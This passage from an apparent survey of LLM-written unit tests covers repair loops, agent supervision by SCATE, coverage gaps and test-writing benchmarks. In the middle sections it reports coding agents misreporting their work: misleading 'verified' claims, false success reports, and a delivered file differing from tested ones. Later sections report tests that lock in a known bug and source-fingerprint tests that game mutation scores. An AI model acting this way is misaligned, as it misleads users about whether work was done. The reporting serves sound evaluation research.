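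Results with GPT-4o separate the effect of valid set-up from that of information about branches:

| Version | Tests that compile | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatTester | 87.21% | 52.78% |
| With EvoSuite's examples | 98.03% | 48.82% |
| With branch descriptions | 85.68% | 68.09% |
| With both | 95.80% | 73.30% |

EvoSuite's examples made almost every test compile, but branch coverage fell by 4 points. The same examples raised coverage by 9 points with GPT-3.5, so the effect depends on the model. The complete system took about 4 to 6 seconds longer per method than ChatTester.

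### Systems that still use repair loops

*Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues, 2026) combines templates with a repair loop for openSIL, the C code that starts up AMD's processors. The templates mark where the model may add code, and the model receives a list of existing helper functions so that it doesn't define them again. It then corrects errors from the compiler and the linker, which joins the compiled parts.

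The system produced tests that compiled for 73 of 76 functions. For functions of up to 70 lines, it typically needed two or three rounds. Common errors included missing header files, unresolved names, duplicate definitions and calls that did not match the real signature.

On 48 of the functions, a version that told the model which lines remained uncovered averaged 98.8% line coverage. When the researchers also supplied similar tests and helper libraries from the project, coverage fell to 94.7%. The fall was largest for the eight longest functions, from 94.3% to 79.9%. Bach and colleagues suggest that integrating the libraries used up rounds that could have improved coverage.

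Stronger models may also make repair loops more reliable. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (Lee, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MockMill, a tool that looks for existing tests that replace a class with a mock. The code that developers wrote to set up the mock contains real method names, arguments and return values, which the model uses to write tests of the real class. If a repair fails, MockMill prompts the model to try a significantly different approach, which may help prevent the repeated errors that the CATGen researchers saw.

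| Model | Compiles at first | Compiles after repair | Median line coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 58% | $0.008 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 100% | 93% | $0.018 |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 100% | 91% | $0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 100% | 94% | $0.513 |

All the tests from the three newer models eventually compiled, and at least 98.6% passed. The study covers only ten classes from six public projects. MockMill also treats failing tests as wrong, so its repairs could hide real bugs. Even so, the results suggest that the repair loops in the CATGen study may have performed poorly partly because they used smaller models.

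## Coding agents: what still limits coverage when the tests run

A coding agent can look up a method before calling it, and if the compiler rejects an invented one, the agent can correct the call before handing over the work. The finished tests may all run and still cover little of the code.

In an example from *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to write tests for the `DefaultParser` class in the Commons CLI library and to maximise coverage. The agent described its tests as "generated and verified" and said they ran successfully. It reported their coverage, about 42% of lines and 31% of branches, only when the researchers asked.

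### Lazy generation

Gu and colleagues call this lazy generation. The agent stops early and avoids complicated code, even when the prompt asks for as much coverage as possible. They cite *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) for the term, though that paper uses "lazy" for a slightly different shortcut. In that study, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given tasks in a company's management software. One task allowed orders only from American vendors. Instead of checking each vendor's country, the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the vendor's name. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

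Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agents received. A bad import or a wrong field name raises an exception, but a poor business decision does not. The same explanation fits the parser tests. A call to `p.addParcel(1500)` produces a compiler error, while a missing test for heavy parcels produces no message unless the agent measures coverage. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly distinguishes a call to a non-existent API, which a check against the real environment would catch at once, from a shortcut that passes because the check has a gap.

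Gemini CLI's report may have contained no false statement, since the tests existed and ran, but it was misleading because the request was for maximum coverage. Other reports make false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) read 435 reports from real conversations and found that 37.24% made at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

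Agents do not stop early on every kind of task. On bug fixes, according to *Termination Lag* (2026), they "solve early but stop late".

### How SCATE supervises an agent

SCATE takes the place of a developer who keeps asking the agent for more tests. Before each run, it chooses one of three actions:

- **Continue.** The agent gets the standard prompt, which tells it to find gaps in coverage, add tests and repair any that fail.
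- **Analyse.** The agent gets the same prompt and a tool that lists up to ten methods with uncovered code. For each method, the tool shows the path with the most uncovered statements and the outside methods that the code calls.
- **Stop.** The existing tests become the final result.

For `DefaultParser`, the tool listed `handleConcatenatedOptions`, a method that reads several options written together. The tool also gave the conditions on the path to the uncovered lines and real method names from other classes, such as `Options.hasOption`. The analysis can therefore help with both invented names and unsuitable values.

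The choice depends on the class's length, the complexity of its methods, the number of methods it contains or calls, its current line and branch coverage, and the amount of decision-making code that remains uncovered. From these, SCATE estimates the reward for continuing and for analysing, and adds a bonus where it has little data. Stopping always scores zero, so SCATE stops when both other actions score below zero.

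The reward starts from the share of the remaining gap that a run closes. If line coverage rises from L₀ to L₁ and branch coverage from B₀ to B₁, the gain is:

```
gain = ½ × [ (L₁ − L₀) / (1 − L₀) + (B₁ − B₀) / (1 − B₀) ]
```

Raising both figures from 90% to 95% gives a gain of 0.5, the same as raising them from zero to 50%. SCATE multiplies the gain by a factor that grows with the complexity of the newly covered code, then subtracts the run's cost in dollars. A run with no gain scores −0.5 minus its cost. After each run, SCATE updates its estimates with the actual reward. This type of learned rule is called a contextual bandit.

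SCATE keeps a new version of the test file only if it compiles, every test passes, and neither line nor branch coverage has fallen. Otherwise it restores the previous version. An invented call that the agent fails to correct can waste a run, but it cannot reduce the coverage earlier tests achieved.

### Most of the gain came from repetition

SCATE learned its rule on 40 Java classes, and the researchers evaluated it on 80 others from the same 14 projects. They chose complex classes, with a median length of about 417 lines. Gemini CLI used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and started with no tests for each class.

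| Gemini CLI | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Cost per class | Time per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 43.8% | $0.079 | 1.5 min |
| One run with analysis | 49.6% | 43.9% | $0.085 | 2.1 min |
| Eight runs | 77.3% | 70.2% | $0.797 | 16.5 min |
| Eight runs with analysis | 74.7% | 67.5% | $0.567 | 14.5 min |
| SCATE, 7.9 runs on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | $0.693 | 15.1 min |

The paper's headline improvement of 30.9% in branch coverage is the percentage-point difference between SCATE and a single run. Eight plain runs without a supervisor achieved 26.4 of those points, or 85% of the gain. SCATE added the other 4.5 points and cost 13% less than the eight plain runs. It also raised the mutation score from 59.6% to 64.7%.

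The last 4.5 points could come from SCATE's ability to stop early on easy classes and spend up to ten runs on hard ones, to roll back bad runs, or to use the analysis selectively. The comparison does not separate these effects, but the analysis did not help as a routine step, since eight runs with it covered fewer branches than eight runs without it. PANTA, the same researchers' system designed around uncovered paths, also reached 70.2% on these classes with the same model, so plain repetition by an agent did just as well.

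The gains from repetition shrank quickly. In the SCATE experiment, average coverage rose by 43.8 points in the first run, 11.9 in the second and 0.8 in the tenth.

The researchers also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A single run covered 79.0% of branches for $0.518, which is higher coverage at a lower cost than Gemini CLI with SCATE. Adding SCATE raised coverage to 84.9% and the cost to $1.143, with an average of 2.1 runs. Gu and colleagues don't report results for two runs of Claude Code without SCATE, so repetition may account for most of this gain too. Training the supervisor cost another $48.40 for Gemini CLI and $127 for Claude Code.

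All the tests that SCATE accepted compiled and passed. However, the paper does not report how many runs SCATE rolled back or why, so invented calls may still have reduced coverage somewhat by wasting runs.

### Values and branches that passing tests miss

Running tests gives no information about values that no test tried. Shi and colleagues looked for values that the working tests missed when GPT-5.4 and three other models wrote tests for self-contained Java functions. The models wrote these tests using prompts and short feedback loops rather than as full coding agents.

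| Value passed to the function | Share of cases in which a test tried it |
|---|---|
| Negative number | 23.8% |
| Null | 34.8% |
| Empty text, list or array | 38.8% |
| True or false | more than 93% |

Negative, null and empty values made up three-quarters of the cases the researchers checked. The true shares may be higher, because their tool could not work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments.

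The omissions do not always lower coverage. In one of their examples, the condition is `obj == null || obj.isEmpty()`, and two tests, one with an empty text and one with a non-empty text, take both branches without trying null. Similarly, a parcel of −200 grams takes the same branch of `add` as one of 200 grams, so `lightParcel` and `heavyParcel` do not reveal that the method accepts a negative weight.

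Error-handling code is a larger gap. The researchers emptied `catch` blocks, which run after an exception, and at least one test failed as a result in only 10% of cases. For the `default` part of a `switch` statement, which handles values that no other case covers, the figure was 31%. To reach a `catch` block, a test usually has to cause an error on purpose, for instance with a mock that throws an exception.

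Better prompts helped considerably. When GPT-5.4 simply wrote the tests, they covered 33% of the null cases. Coverage rose to 66% when the model first planned the inputs and branches to test, and to 69% when it was also shown which planted faults its tests had missed. The model could evidently write such tests but often didn't unless prompted. The same weakness appeared with negative and empty values in much simpler functions, so complicated code is not the only cause.

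### Tests in agents' pull requests

Agents working on real projects often have a main task other than writing tests, such as adding a feature. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five agents, including Codex and Claude Code. Of the 4,387 that changed code under test, 50.4% changed no tests.

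A change may not need a new test if the project's existing tests already cover it. The researchers ran existing tests on changes that developers had accepted, and the tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python.

For accepted pull requests that did include test changes, they measured coverage of the changed lines with and without the agent's contribution:

| | Java | Python |
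|---|---|---|
| Pull requests measured | 64 | 605 |
| Coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Coverage with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which coverage rose | 35.9% | 22.5% |

Of the pull requests with no improvement, 42.2% in Java already had full coverage, compared with 8% in Python. In Python, 74.8% added new tests that did not cover the agent's own changed lines. It is impossible to tell from coverage figures alone whether such a test stopped at a bad call or tested something else. Dipongkor and colleagues favour the second explanation, which is plausible because developers had accepted these changes.

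Error handling was again a weak point. Tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch exceptions and 86.0% of the Java ones, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

### Stronger agents in late 2026

Finished tests from the strongest agents now contain almost no invented calls, and coverage is much higher. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* compares three agents on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. The researchers removed the developers' tests and asked each agent to write new ones. They also renamed parts of the code, which made it harder for a model to rely on names it remembered from training.

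| Tests written by | Line coverage, all projects | Line coverage, large projects | Mutation score, all projects | Mutation score, large projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.6% | 90.5% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 91.3% | 87.5% | 77.6% | 64.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 75.5% | 72.4% | 54.6% |
| The projects' developers | 76.2% | 73.0% | 62.5% | 56.6% |

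Fewer than 0.2% of any agent's final tests failed. But on large projects, which here means only 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex's tests covered little more than the developers' tests did. The study does not report branch coverage.

Models can still invent methods even though the agents' failure rate is low. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 models and found that even the one with the lowest hallucination rate called Java standard-library methods that do not exist, in a task that was possible to complete. The agents' failure rate is probably low in large part because they run their drafts and correct them.

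In one Codex run on geometer, a Python geometry library, for example, the agent ran its 93 tests four times. At first 16 failed, then 3, then 1, and finally none. The agent then finished without measuring coverage. In 55.7% of 675 Codex runs, the agent never tried to measure it.

The researchers wrote a new prompt instructing Codex to list every source file, work out expected results independently, measure coverage, and test important code that remained uncovered. On 41 projects, line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. Because the prompt changed several things at once, these results don't show how much of the gain came from measuring coverage.

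An instruction to make every test pass can also preserve a bug. In another geometer run, the agent noticed that the library calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². The prompt did not allow changes to the library, and the agent wrote a test that expected the wrong answer. That test covers the method and passes, but would fail if someone corrected the formula.

### Many attempts, merged

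Kammler and Sobania (2026), in *Testuary*, use repetition more systematically. Their system prompts a model for 25 separate sets of tests for the same file and merges them, keeping only the tests needed to preserve coverage and fault detection. One agent then works on the remaining gaps in coverage, and another works on planted faults that the tests still miss. They tried it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 45 Python files of 170 to 5,701 lines.

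| | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Average single set of tests | 89.9% | 70.4% |
| 25 sets, merged | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| After the coverage agent | 99.9% | 83.2% |
| After the mutation agent | 99.9% | 98.6% |

Most of the benefit of merging came from the first five sets. On the most complex file, merging all 25 sets raised branch coverage by more than 20 percentage points.

Testuary handles invented names mainly by deleting the code that depends on them. If a test file imports a name that does not exist, Python's pytest tool may stop before running any tests. Testuary removes the import, then any test that fails without it. The system does not need to find the right name, because a correct call in one of the other 24 sets can make up for the loss. Kammler and Sobania do not report how many imports or tests it removed for this reason.

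Some tests compared the program's source code, or a short fingerprint calculated from it, with a fixed value. Such a test fails whenever anyone alters the code, so it appears to detect every planted fault and gets a high mutation score without checking the program's behaviour. Testuary removes these tests.

The approach uses an average of 6.11 million tokens per file, compared with 1.59 million for CoverUp, which covered 87.6% of branches with the same model. The files are public, so DeepSeek's training data may include their original tests.

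### Testing from a specification

All these agents could read the code they were testing. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a written description of what each of 165 applications should do, then planted faults that each broke a single requirement.

| | Tests that pass on the correct program | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
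| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |

The reference tests detect every fault, so a perfect score was possible. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the same descriptions passed 92.7% of the reference tests, so misunderstanding the descriptions was not the main problem. Letting agents run the correct program while they wrote the tests did not raise their scores.

Egashira and colleagues found that the agents wrote too few tests and missed important combinations of inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference sets contain. One application has a `run` command that accepts several files, and the researchers planted a fault that made it ignore the second file. Claude Opus 5 detected the fault with a test that used two files. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one file, so it passed on both the correct and the faulty program.
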